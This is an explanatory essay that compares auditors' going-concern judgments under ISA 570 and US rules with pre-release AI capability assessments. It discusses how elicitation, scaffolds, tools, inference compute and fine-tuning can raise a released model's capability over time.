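# Going-concern judgments as a model for AI risk assessments before release

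## What auditors say about the future and what AI assessments leave out

A going-concern judgment is an auditor's conclusion on whether a company can continue operating over a stated period, usually at least twelve months. Most of an audit covers what the company earned, owned and owed up to the closing date of its accounts, but the going-concern judgment is about the future. Lenders and investors want to know whether the company will still exist when their money falls due, and the auditor has to address the question even though nobody can be certain of the answer. The revised standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025) requires the auditor's evaluation to cover at least twelve months from the date the company approves its accounts, for accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

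Before an AI model is released, its developer and sometimes an outside evaluator test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or do other serious harm. The developer then publishes the results, usually in a document called a system card. Such a pre-deployment assessment typically describes one version of the model, tested with one set of tools on certain dates. The testing period can be short. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from AI, got access to the OpenAI model on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later. The model changed even during those eighteen days. An early variant, which SecureBio ran with the separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the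 screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request.

Assessors know that their results describe a model at the time of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its capability tests a "lower bound" because more prompting, further training, longer runs or different software could bring out more than the testers saw. It does not estimate how far the same model might exceed that bound in a year, which is roughly the kind of statement an auditor has to make about a company.

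### The basic terms

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn text into more text. The developer sets the weights by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, which produces a *base model*. Post-training then turns the base model into one that follows instructions and works through problems. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction. It follows one base model through several stages of pretraining, then compares base models with their post-trained versions. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of examples. It changes the weights but needs far less computing power than training a new base model. In one test that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model is given a small open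 base model, one data-center chip and five hours, and has to train the base model towards the score of a professionally finished version.

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. Some developers call it a "harness". *Tools* are other programs the model can use, such as a web search, a terminal for running code or an email account. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a model, as opposed to training it. More of it allows longer reasoning or several attempts in parallel. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more parallel computing.

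*Elicitation* is the work evaluators do to bring out the most a model can do, and under-elicitation is falling short of that. The cause can be a simple technical problem. *DCAS* (2026) reports that two open models failed completely inside Claude Code, a widely used coding scaffold, because its fixed limit on how much text a model handles at once did not suit them. They produced real scores once the experimenters worked around the limit. Safety training also gets in the way, since a model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered. On a 60-question test about hands-on problems in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The expert level was 80%, so whether Astra reached it depended on how refusals were counted.

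A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model behind both had reached the lower one, CB-1, because it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged that it had not reached CB-2, which would require it to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards, stricter for the public and looser for vetted users. Safeguards limit what a user can get out of a model but don't change its underlying capability. Whether a model meets a threshold often depends on more than its weights. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, GPT-6 Astra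 meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity "with the right tools and access".

In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and fine-tune the model. In a *closed release*, the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can change or withdraw a closed model after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight one.

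### One model, a year later

Suppose a company tests a new closed model, the fictional Marlin 1, in the first two weeks of February. The testers give it 100 hacking tasks, with a plain scaffold, a terminal and one attempt at each task. Marlin 1 solves 30. The company's policy sets the capability threshold at 60, so the testers report that the model is comfortably below it, and the company releases the model on March 1.

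| Month | What happens | Best score with Marlin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| February | The company tests the model | 30 |
| April | Outside researchers repeat the test with prompting methods that were already public in February | 38 |
| June | The company sells a new agent product that gives Marlin 1 a browser and a long-term memory | 47 |
| September | Prices fall; users run ten attempts at once and keep whichever works | 55 |
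| December | Somebody uses a newer, stronger model to write a better scaffold for Marlin 1 | 62 |
| Next February | The company releases Marlin 2, which solves 78 | 62 |

On March 1 of the following year, Marlin 1's weights are identical to the ones the testers examined. Since December, however, a customer with the right scaffold and enough money has been able to get the model past the threshold. The testers' figure of 30 is still a correct record of what they observed, but it is now a poor guide to what the model can do when others use it.

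If Marlin had been open-weight, outsiders could also have made it better at hacking by fine-tuning it on hacking problems, and they could have trained away its refusals. The original file would again have stayed the same while altered copies circulated.

The steady climb in the table's example is an assumption, and real histories are less regular. Changes around a model can make it perform worse. *DCAS* reports that four leading mid-sized open models were fine-tuned for coding, and each performed worse on at least one scaffold it had not trained on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best scaffolds from outside developers reliably beat a minimal one on software tasks, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes signs that the two were converging. How often a steady climb happens, and how far it goes, has to be measured.

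### Missed, added and successor capability

The figures for Marlin rise for different reasons, and people who discuss "how much better models will be next year" often run them together.

*Missed capability* is anything a model could already do on the assessment date, with the means then available, but did not show in the tests. In the example it is the step from 30 to 38, which better elicitation would have found. A test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that an evaluator could easily miss a large capability. OpenAI had the model attack a widely used browser with up to 64 subagents (helper copies that work on parts of the job). Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, on a build that lacked some of the product's defences, and needed 12 more hours to adapt it to the official release. A tester who stopped after one day would have recorded no complete attack. AISI acknowledges that its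 own results may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

*Added capability* is what people can do with the same model only because something changed after the assessment: a new scaffold, new tools, fine-tuning or cheaper inference compute. The steps from 38 to 62 are added capability. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) expresses the underlying point as a formula, B = f(M, S, C). Behaviour in use (B) depends on the model's weights (M), the scaffold (S) and the context (C), which includes the users, the kind of task and the oversight. In the paper's example, a medical assistant answers a query straight away in one hospital system, while in another a scaffold makes it ask about allergies and current medication first. The advice may differ even though the weights are identical, so testing M alone cannot determine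 B. The paper is about whether models behave well, but the same reasoning applies to what they can do.

OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and on September 29 added an appendix to the model's card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model and can work under a new kind of time budget. OpenAI ran new tests of the dots' alignment, resistance to manipulation and safeguards, but for biological and cybersecurity capability the appendix refers to the earlier results. This mattered little for cybersecurity, because Astra was already at Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. In biology it was at High, one level below, so a more persistent agent could in principle have reached Critical.

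*Successor capability* is capability that comes with a different model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, judging by the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5. Most of the well-known charts of AI progress show this kind of growth. AISI's trend lines, for instance, connect the best model so far to the one that surpassed it, so a steep line doesn't show how much any one model improved after its release.

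The line between missed and added gains is not always clear. A scaffold written in June could perhaps have been written in February, so its gain could be called either. A workable rule is to count as missed whatever a competent evaluator could have found at the time with published methods and a reasonable budget. By that rule, gains from a high-compute setting that goes on sale with the model count as missed if nobody tests it. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for the parallel-compute version of GPT-5 because it considered the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card of its own, according to a LessWrong post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. For GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI ran separate tests where it thought the setting could matter. The proxy argument may well hold for the tone of a model's answers,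 but it is weaker for capability, since customers pay for the Pro setting because it solves harder problems.

Product names don't reliably show whether a model is an updated version of an old one or a successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate card for an "October 2026 update" to two models that kept their names. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that picks a model for each question, and OpenAI kept training the router on user behaviour after release. The base model is the most useful dividing line. Improvements to an existing base model count as added capability and a new base model makes a successor, though outsiders cannot always tell which they have been given.

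Newer models can also make older ones more capable. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a builder model receives 2% of a benchmark to practice on and has to write a scaffold that raises another model's score on the full benchmark. The other model's weights do not change. The December step in the Marlin example works this way, so a forecast for an old model has to take newer models into account.

### The question

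Should an assessor certify only the capability measured on a date, or also give a forward-looking opinion? Such an opinion would be a signed statement of how capable or risky a model will be over a stated period, and under what conditions. For Marlin 1, the testers would have had to write in February whether they expected anyone to reach 60 tasks within the year, how sure they were, and what they were assuming about prices, tools and access to the weights. The opinion would cover capability added during the period, with an allowance for what the tests had missed. Marlin 2 would get a separate assessment.

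Current practice only partly accounts for future developments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to prepare the test version of its model with regard to "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem". This is a sensible guard against overlooking capabilities, but it doesn't cover tools developed later. The graders credited the developer for recognising that automated research could produce unexpected enhancements, but gave it only 25% overall on the criterion because it explained little about how it allowed for them.

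An alternative is to let assessments expire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can be accurate when the auditor reaches it and misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. That would protect readers from stale results without requiring anyone to make predictions. But Marlin's developer would not have learned from it in February which safeguards to have ready by December. For an open-weight model, the expiry would come too late for the most important decision, because the developer would already have released the weights. The case for a forward-looking opinion depends on whether anyone can forecast added capability well enough to improve on "we do not know". If nobody can, a signed forecast might do harm by giving reassurance that the evidence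 does not support.

### Where the analogy is inverted

An auditor judges whether a business will survive, which its managers also want, so the auditor can weigh their plans for keeping it alive. An AI evaluator judges whether dangerous capabilities will stay absent from a model, but the model's developer and customers spend the year trying to make it more useful. Many of the skills involved, such as finding faults in software, are the same ones that make it dangerous. Ordinary commercial success therefore makes the model more likely to develop the capabilities that a clean opinion would rule out.

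The evidence also differs. A company in difficulty usually shows signs of it, such as overdue loans or shrinking cash. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. An evaluator who expects the model to lack the ability for another year has to argue from these ambiguous failures.

A forward-looking opinion on whether a capability will stay absent has no purpose once a model has crossed the threshold for it. GPT-6 Astra has already crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but an opinion on the Critical level in biology would still be useful. OpenAI uses four tests for that level, and Astra passed none of them. On one, which involves predicting how well altered virus shells will package their genetic cargo, it scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529,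 so the new model brought no gain on this test. The opinion would have to judge questions such as whether a year of better scaffolds and more inference compute would bring one.

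## How an auditor reaches a going-concern conclusion

Auditors follow a written procedure when they judge whether a company can stay in business. Many countries outside the United States use the IAASB's standards, and the one on going concern is ISA 570 (Revised 2024). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) reproduces it in full, with six model audit reports.

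The auditor has to reach two conclusions, one of which is whether the accounts use the right basis. Companies normally prepare their accounts on the *going concern basis*, which assumes that they will stay in business. For example, a machine appears at its cost less wear rather than at what it would fetch in a hurried sale. This basis is wrong only if management intends to liquidate the company or stop trading, or has no realistic alternative to doing so.

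The auditor also concludes whether a *material uncertainty* exists, meaning that events or conditions "may cast significant doubt" on the company's ability to continue. That phrase applies when a threat is so large and so likely that, unless management's plans reduce it, the company may be unable to carry on and pay its debts in the normal course of business. The definition gives no percentage for how likely the threat must be. A company in serious trouble can have a material uncertainty and still be right to use the going concern basis.

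### Why the IAASB revised the standard

The IAASB revised ISA 570, last revised in 2015, after corporate failures led people to question what auditors were responsible for. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff document, the pandemic, war and an uncertain economy added to the pressure. All 18 board members voted for the new text in December 2024. It applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so companies that use the calendar year will first be affected in their 2027 accounts, which auditors will mostly sign in 2028.

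The IAASB made a contested change to the twelve-month look-forward period, which now starts when the accounts are approved. It used to start at the date of the accounts, so if a company closed its books on December 31 and approved them at the end of June, half the period had already passed. Some critics argued that the IAASB was imposing accounting duties on management, which is outside its remit. Others worried about the cost, and some wanted the change to cover only publicly listed companies. The IAASB replied that the auditor merely asks management to look further ahead, and that the international accounting rules set a minimum period rather than a maximum. It applied the change to unlisted companies too, partly because they may take a long time to approve their accounts.

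### Management makes the assessment

The company's managers assess whether it can continue, and the auditor evaluates their assessment. For a simple business, the assessment can be a budget and a short cash forecast. A company with complicated borrowing may need several scenarios, including bad ones. If managers have made no assessment, the auditor asks them to make one but does not do it for them. If they refuse, the auditor may lack the evidence to give any opinion on the accounts.

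When managers' assessment covers less than twelve months from the approval of the financial statements, the auditor has to ask them to extend it. They can decline and explain why. A profitable company with no cash worries may be able to satisfy the auditor with other information.

The auditor's duties beyond the assessment period are limited, because later events are more uncertain. The auditor has to ask managers whether they know of any later event or condition that could threaten the company, but need not search for one. If the auditor or managers know of one, such as a vital licence that expires in month fifteen, the auditor asks managers to evaluate how much it matters and may also ask them to extend the assessment to include it.

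### Risks before remedies

From the planning stage onwards, the auditor looks for events or conditions that could cast significant doubt on the company's survival. The standard's examples include:

- loans that will soon fall due, with no realistic prospect of renewal or repayment
- repeated negative cash flow from operations
- suppliers who start to demand cash on delivery
- the loss of a major customer, a licence or key staff
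- a lawsuit that the company could not afford to lose
- a cyberattack that stops the business for a long time

Some of these may be harmless alone and serious in combination.

The auditor must identify them "before consideration of any related mitigating factors" in management's plans. This principle stood in the guidance of the draft standard, and the IAASB moved it into the requirements after some respondents asked for more prominence. The order matters because a plan can hide the problem it is meant to solve. If managers could subtract an expected refinancing first, a company with a large loan falling due would appear to have no problem, and the auditor would have no particular reason to examine the refinancing. (For an AI model, the developer's safeguards would be the closest counterpart to such plans.)

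The auditor also checks whether managers have left anything out of their assessment. An omission may point to weak internal controls, and a deliberate one raises doubts about the managers' honesty.

### Testing the assessment

The auditor examines the method, the significant assumptions and the data behind management's assessment. The method has to suit the company, and the arithmetic has to be right. The assumptions have to agree with each other and with those managers use elsewhere. If managers forecast strong sales in the going-concern assessment but weak sales when they value the company's factories, they have to explain the difference. The data have to be relevant and reliable.

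The auditor can test the managers' cash forecast by comparing what they assumed a year ago with what happened, and by checking how the forecast changes under pessimistic assumptions. Some auditors also use statistical models that predict bankruptcy.

Managers have an interest in a favourable answer, so the auditor looks for signs of bias. Managers may prefer their own assumptions to market data, change their method without a good reason, or keep the old one even though the economy has changed. Each judgment may be reasonable on its own even when all of them favour the same conclusion. The auditor also must not design tests to favour evidence that supports management or to leave out evidence against it.

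### Testing the remedies

If the auditor finds serious threats, they then consider management's plans for dealing with them. These may include selling property, borrowing, delaying spending or raising new capital. The auditor evaluates whether the plans are feasible and sufficient, and whether managers intend to carry them out and are able to.

Managers' intent to carry out a plan and their ability to do so require different evidence. Board minutes, approved budgets and a record of keeping past commitments can all show intent. Ability may depend on the terms of existing loans, on regulators or on a lender's decision. When an owner or another company promises support, the auditor also needs evidence of that party's intent and ability. A written promise can establish intent, but the auditor still has to find out whether the supporter has the money.

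Evidence from lenders is often weak, since some will not confirm in writing that they will renew a loan. The auditor can ask the lender why, and whether the reason is specific to this company. The auditor may also ask managers about other sources of money. If there are none, a material uncertainty may exist.

The standard sets a fairly low bar for that conclusion. A material uncertainty exists if the plans are unlikely to be sufficient, if they *may* not be feasible, or if managers or outside supporters *may* lack the intent or ability to act. The auditor does not have to believe that the company will probably fail.

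### The possible conclusions

An audit report contains an opinion on the accounts and, in most cases, a separate section on going concern. An *unmodified* opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. A *qualified* opinion means they are fair "except for" a stated problem, and an *adverse* opinion means they are not. In a *disclaimer*, the auditor gives no opinion.

| What the auditor concludes | Opinion on the accounts | Section on going concern |
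|---|---|---|
| The basis is appropriate and there is no material uncertainty | Unmodified | "Going Concern": the auditor has "not identified a material uncertainty" |
| A material uncertainty exists and the accounts disclose it adequately | Unmodified | "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern": the auditor points to the company's note and states that the uncertainty exists |
| A material uncertainty exists and the accounts do not disclose it adequately | Qualified or adverse | Same heading: the auditor refers readers to the reasons for the qualified or adverse opinion |
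| The going concern basis is wrong | Adverse | None, unless the law requires one |
| The evidence is too thin to conclude, and the possible effects are pervasive | Disclaimer | None, unless the law requires one |

(These opinions assume that the auditor has found no other problem with the accounts.)

The second row can confuse readers because the auditor gives a clean opinion on the accounts and, in the same report, warns that the company may not survive. The two are consistent because the opinion covers whether the accounts are accurate, including what they disclose about that risk.

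In every going-concern section, the auditor must explain that their conclusions rest on evidence up to the date of the report and "are not a guarantee" that the company will continue. The standard states that the auditor "cannot predict such future events or conditions", and that managers can make a reasonable judgment that later turns out to be wrong.

If a listed company's managers needed significant judgment to conclude that there was no material uncertainty, the auditor's report must also refer to any note about that judgment and describe how the audit team evaluated the managers' assessment. The Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB, considers this transparency about "close calls" useful to investors (PIOB (2025)). The description should be specific to the company, but the auditor should generally not be the first to publish facts about the company and may instead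 press managers to disclose them.

### An example: a loan due in month eight

Brackwell is a fictional, unlisted maker of garden tools. Its financial year ends on December 31, 2027, and it plans to approve the accounts on March 31, 2028. It owes a bank €24 million, due on November 30, 2028, eight months after approval. Managers plan to replace the loan with a five-year loan of €18 million from the same bank.

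**Management's assessment.** The managers' forecast ends on December 31, 2028, only nine months after approval. The auditor asks them to extend it to March 31, 2029, and they agree.

The auditor identifies risks before considering remedies. Brackwell will have €6 million in cash on March 31 and expects to add €0.5 million a month after interest. By the end of November it will have €10 million, which is €14 million less than it owes. Without counting the planned refinancing, the auditor records the loan as an event that may cast significant doubt on Brackwell's ability to continue as a going concern.

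A year earlier, managers had forecast €0.6 million a month, but Brackwell made €0.4 million. The auditor therefore also tests the current forecast with a much more pessimistic figure of €0.1 million a month.

| € million | Management's forecast | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Cash on March 31, 2028 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cash from eight months of business | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Loan repayment | −24.0 | −24.0 |
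| **Position without refinancing** | **−14.0** | **−17.2** |
| Planned new loan | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| **Position with refinancing** | **4.0** | **0.8** |

**Testing the remedy.** The new loan would be just enough even in the pessimistic case. Board minutes and a formal application to the bank show that Brackwell intends to borrow, but it is harder to establish that it will be able to. The bank will not decide until September and will confirm nothing in writing. It tells the auditor that it treats all borrowers this way, so its silence doesn't suggest particular doubts about Brackwell, but it doesn't commit the bank to lending either. The bank renewed the loan once before, in 2023, but the warehouse that secures it has since lost value. Selling the warehouse would raise about €5 million, far less than the shortfall.

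**Conclusion.** The going concern basis is appropriate, because managers intend to keep trading and have a realistic way to do so. But Brackwell may be unable to carry out its plan, and it has no adequate alternative. The auditor concludes that a material uncertainty exists. Managers describe the loan, the shortfall and the plan in Note 3 to the accounts, and state there that a material uncertainty exists. The auditor gives an unmodified opinion and, adapting the model report, adds this section:

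> **Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern**
>
> We draw attention to Note 3, which indicates that Brackwell must repay €24 million on November 30, 2028, and has not yet secured new financing. As stated in Note 3, these conditions indicate a material uncertainty that may cast significant doubt on Brackwell's ability to continue as a going concern. This matter does not change our opinion on the accounts. We have concluded that Brackwell's use of the going concern basis of accounting is appropriate. Our conclusions are based on the audit evidence we obtained up to the date of this report and do not guarantee that Brackwell will continue as a going concern.

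Small changes in the facts could change the auditor's conclusion. If the bank had made a binding commitment before March 31, the auditor could have found no material uncertainty. If Note 3 had given the loan's size and due date but not mentioned the state of the refinancing or called it a material uncertainty, the opinion would probably have been qualified, as in a model report with similar facts. Another model report, on a company that omits the required disclosures entirely, contains an adverse opinion. The opinion would also have been adverse if Brackwell's board had already decided to close the business but still used the going concern basis.

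### The American rules

US public companies and their auditors follow separate going-concern rules. Auditors apply *AS 2415*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Companies follow accounting rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which issued its going-concern guidance, ASU 2014-15, on August 27, 2014, according to IAS Plus' *FASB issues guidance on going concern* (2014). Before then, US accounting rules did not require managers to make a going-concern assessment, although auditors had long had to make one, as KPMG's handbook *Going concern* (2025) explains.

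Both US rules use the term "substantial doubt" instead of "material uncertainty". Under the FASB's rule, substantial doubt exists when a company will *probably* be unable to meet its obligations as they fall due within the year. "Probable" means likely to occur, which KPMG interprets as a high likelihood. *AS 2415* does not define substantial doubt in terms of probability, and some people think it sets a lower bar. The IAS Plus newsletter *FASB issues ASU on going concern* mentions an academic study that put substantial doubt at 50 to 70 percent. Some letters to the FASB put "probable" above 70 percent. An auditor could therefore have substantial doubt about a company whose managers see no need to disclose any. Orenstein's *PCAOB Leaves No Doubt About Going Concern* reports that the PCAOB issued an alert less than a month after the FASB acted, clarifying that the auditors' existing test still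 applied.

Like ISA 570, ASU 2014-15 requires managers to identify the danger before they count unfinished plans. Managers first ask whether the company will probably default without the plans. If so, they may count a plan only if it will probably go ahead and probably solve the problem. The "probable" threshold therefore makes it harder to find a danger in the first step but harder to dismiss one in the second.

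Suppose a company will default unless it gets a new loan, which it has a 60 percent chance of getting, and "probable" means more than 70 percent likely. The overall chance of default is 40 percent, so an auditor who applied a single test, counting the plan to borrow from the start, would find no substantial doubt. In the two-step test, the auditor first finds that default is probable without the loan, then that the loan is not probable, so substantial doubt exists.

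KPMG takes a strict view of plans that depend on outsiders. In one of its examples, a company has refinanced twice in two years and expects no difficulty the third time. But credit has tightened, the collateral has lost value and the company needs a large sum, so KPMG would generally want a binding commitment from the lender. KPMG also does not let a company count the expected proceeds of a stock market flotation, even after the regulator has cleared the offering. Under this approach, Brackwell's managers would have to disclose substantial doubt.

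The period also differs from rule to rule:

| Rule | Who applies it | Start of the period | Length | Brackwell's period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 570 (Revised 2024) | Auditor | Approval of the accounts | At least twelve months | March 31, 2029, or later |
| *AS 2415* | Auditor | Date of the accounts | At most one year | December 31, 2028, or earlier |
| ASU 2014-15 | Management | Issue of the accounts | One year | March 31, 2029, if Brackwell issues them on approval |

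A loan due in November 2028 falls within all three periods. If it were due in February 2029, managers would still have to consider it, but it would fall outside the auditor's own evaluation under *AS 2415*. The auditor would consider it indirectly, when checking whether the accounts contain the disclosures the FASB requires.

*AS 2415* demands less of the auditor in other ways. The auditor need not design procedures specifically to find going-concern problems, because the rest of the audit should reveal them. When there is no substantial doubt, the report need not mention the subject, and readers should not take the omission as assurance. A company's failure within the year does not in itself show that the auditor did a poor job. The PCAOB has a project to consider how to revise the standard.

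*AS 2415* requires an auditor who concludes that there is substantial doubt to use that term, and it prohibits conditional conclusions. One of its examples of prohibited wording includes "Unless the Company is able to obtain financial support, there is substantial doubt". The auditor must judge how likely the support is and then state whether substantial doubt exists.

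## How a released model becomes more capable

An auditor works from a list of events that commonly endanger companies, such as a loan falling due or the loss of a major customer. Someone assessing an AI model for the year ahead needs a similar list of the ways people make models more capable after release. A *post-training enhancement* is any technique that does this without training a new base model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) sorts these techniques into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Today the list should also include more inference compute, many agents working together, and further training by the developer under the same product name.

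### Tools, prompts and scaffolds

Tools give a model abilities and information that its weights lack. Early language models did arithmetic unreliably and had no information about events after their training, so a calculator and a search engine helped a great deal. Toolformer was a fairly small model fine-tuned to use both, along with a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more compute to train. Access to the translator did not improve its translation.

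The most valuable tool for current models may be an ordinary computer. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested models on machine-learning competitions under two arrangements. In one, the model received a description of the data, had to write a complete program, and saw only the error message if the program crashed. In the other, it could open the files, run code and debug its own work. The second arrangement improved results far more than anything else the paper tested.

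Prompting changes only the model's input, and it works by bringing out habits the model learned in training. Around 2022, researchers found that worked examples, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", made models write out intermediate steps and get more answers right. The benefit shrinks once a developer trains the habit in. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on school maths problems. Adding the phrase raised the score of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, from 67.3% to 81.4%. Mathstral, which its developer had trained for mathematical reasoning, scored 83.8% with the bare question and 86.1% with the phrase. It scored at most 74.2% with human-written worked examples, so an evaluator who relied on that standard method would have underestimated the model.

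Software can also write the prompts. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a language model read records of earlier attempts, work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions, keeping the versions that did best. The method left the model's weights unchanged and worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model. Across six tasks, it beat a common form of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

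The benefit of a scaffold is less obvious, since many scaffolds are simple loops around a far more sophisticated model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) explains it with the problem of finding a route through a large network of one-way streets. The model only answers whether a street runs from one junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, queries the model about the next ones, and stops when it reaches the destination or runs out of streets. The search may take thousands of steps, but a single pass through a model uses a fixed number of layers. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about computation, the paper proves that no model of fixed depth can solve every such problem alone, even with a short written chain of reasoning. A scaffold can therefore add an ability that the model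 lacks, as well as reveal one it already has.

They also tested this on competition maths. A scaffold that called a small model 85 times scored 43.6%. The same model, fine-tuned on records of those runs but answering in one pass, levelled off near 36%. A model more than twice the size closed the gap, and a longer chain of reasoning did the same in a simpler arithmetic experiment.

That may be why elaborate scaffolds do so little for the strongest models, which already reason at length. Brilliantov and colleagues compared one plain coding session with four published scaffolds, and none of the scaffolds did better on any frontier model. One scaffold did better, but only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and by a margin within the statistical error. The results in *AI4AI at Test-Time* are more worrying for an assessor of an older or weaker model. GPT-5.4-mini improved somewhat with scaffolds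 it wrote for itself and much more with scaffolds written by stronger models. However, the best of these turned regularities in the benchmark into program code, so the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

### More attempts, more thinking, more agents

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model with a 27% success rate would reach 96% in ten attempts if all tasks were equally hard. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that Llama 3 8B averaged 27% per attempt on 128 maths problems but reached only 61% in ten attempts, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

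Someone also has to pick out the correct attempt. With enough attempts, the same model produced a right answer to 98% of the problems, but a majority vote among its answers was right only about 43% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that a vote settles on the model's most common answer. When that answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

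An imperfect checker also limits how much repeated attempts can improve accuracy. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about nine correct ones and nine wrong ones. A user who picks one of these at random will be right half the time, and more attempts won't change that.

Dangerous capabilities depend heavily on how well attempts can be checked. A hacker can test each attack on a copy of the target, so one success in a thousand attempts may be enough. Someone trying to alter a virus would need laboratory work to tell a good design from a bad one.

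More inference compute can also go into a single long attempt, in which the model explores, notices mistakes and tries again. Evaluators measure this compute in *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models between 10 and 1,000 times the usual token budget and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially in hacking, maths and some software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only when models had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute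 helps most where a model can check its own work.

The returns diminish as spending grows. On its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so steady progress needs exponentially more money. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines how far inference compute can replace training compute. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. The ratio is about 14, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the exchange rate as roughly 25. Beyond some point, more tokens stopped helping.

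Several agents can share a job or try different approaches to it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that returns to one long run eventually flatten, and that separate sessions then achieve more with the same number of tokens. Getting agents to cooperate is harder. In the machine-learning competitions, Brilliantov and colleagues found that three agents working separately did about as well as one. When the agents could message each other, the medal rate was 33.3%, compared with 55.7% for a single agent.

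### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning can improve a skill with little compute if the examples are good. Google fine-tuned its PaLM models on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation that ordinary data cleaning strips out. On hard maths problems, the smallest resulting model beat an ordinary PaLM model 67 times its size. In another case that Davidson and colleagues collected, models wrote their own programming puzzles and trained on the solutions that ran correctly.

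A model can also improve by training on the output of a stronger one. Orca, a small model trained on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. This method cannot improve the best model, because it requires a stronger one, but a year after release most models have stronger ones available to train on.

AI agents can now do some of this training themselves. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent training another model in school maths achieved about 90% of the improvement in the first half of its token budget. On harder tasks, more tokens helped it refine its original strategy but not find a better one.

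The developer has the original training data, the most computing power and records of how people use the model. It may also keep the product's name when it changes the weights. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes three versions of GPT-4o, all from 2024. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. An assessor giving an opinion on "Mythos Preview" would have needed to specify the version.

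### Who can use each route

In the table, "weight holders" are people who have the weights because the developer published them or because they stole them. The cost figures for tools, prompts, scaffolds, choosing among attempts and fine-tuning come from Davidson and colleagues' examples, which all date from 2023 or earlier.

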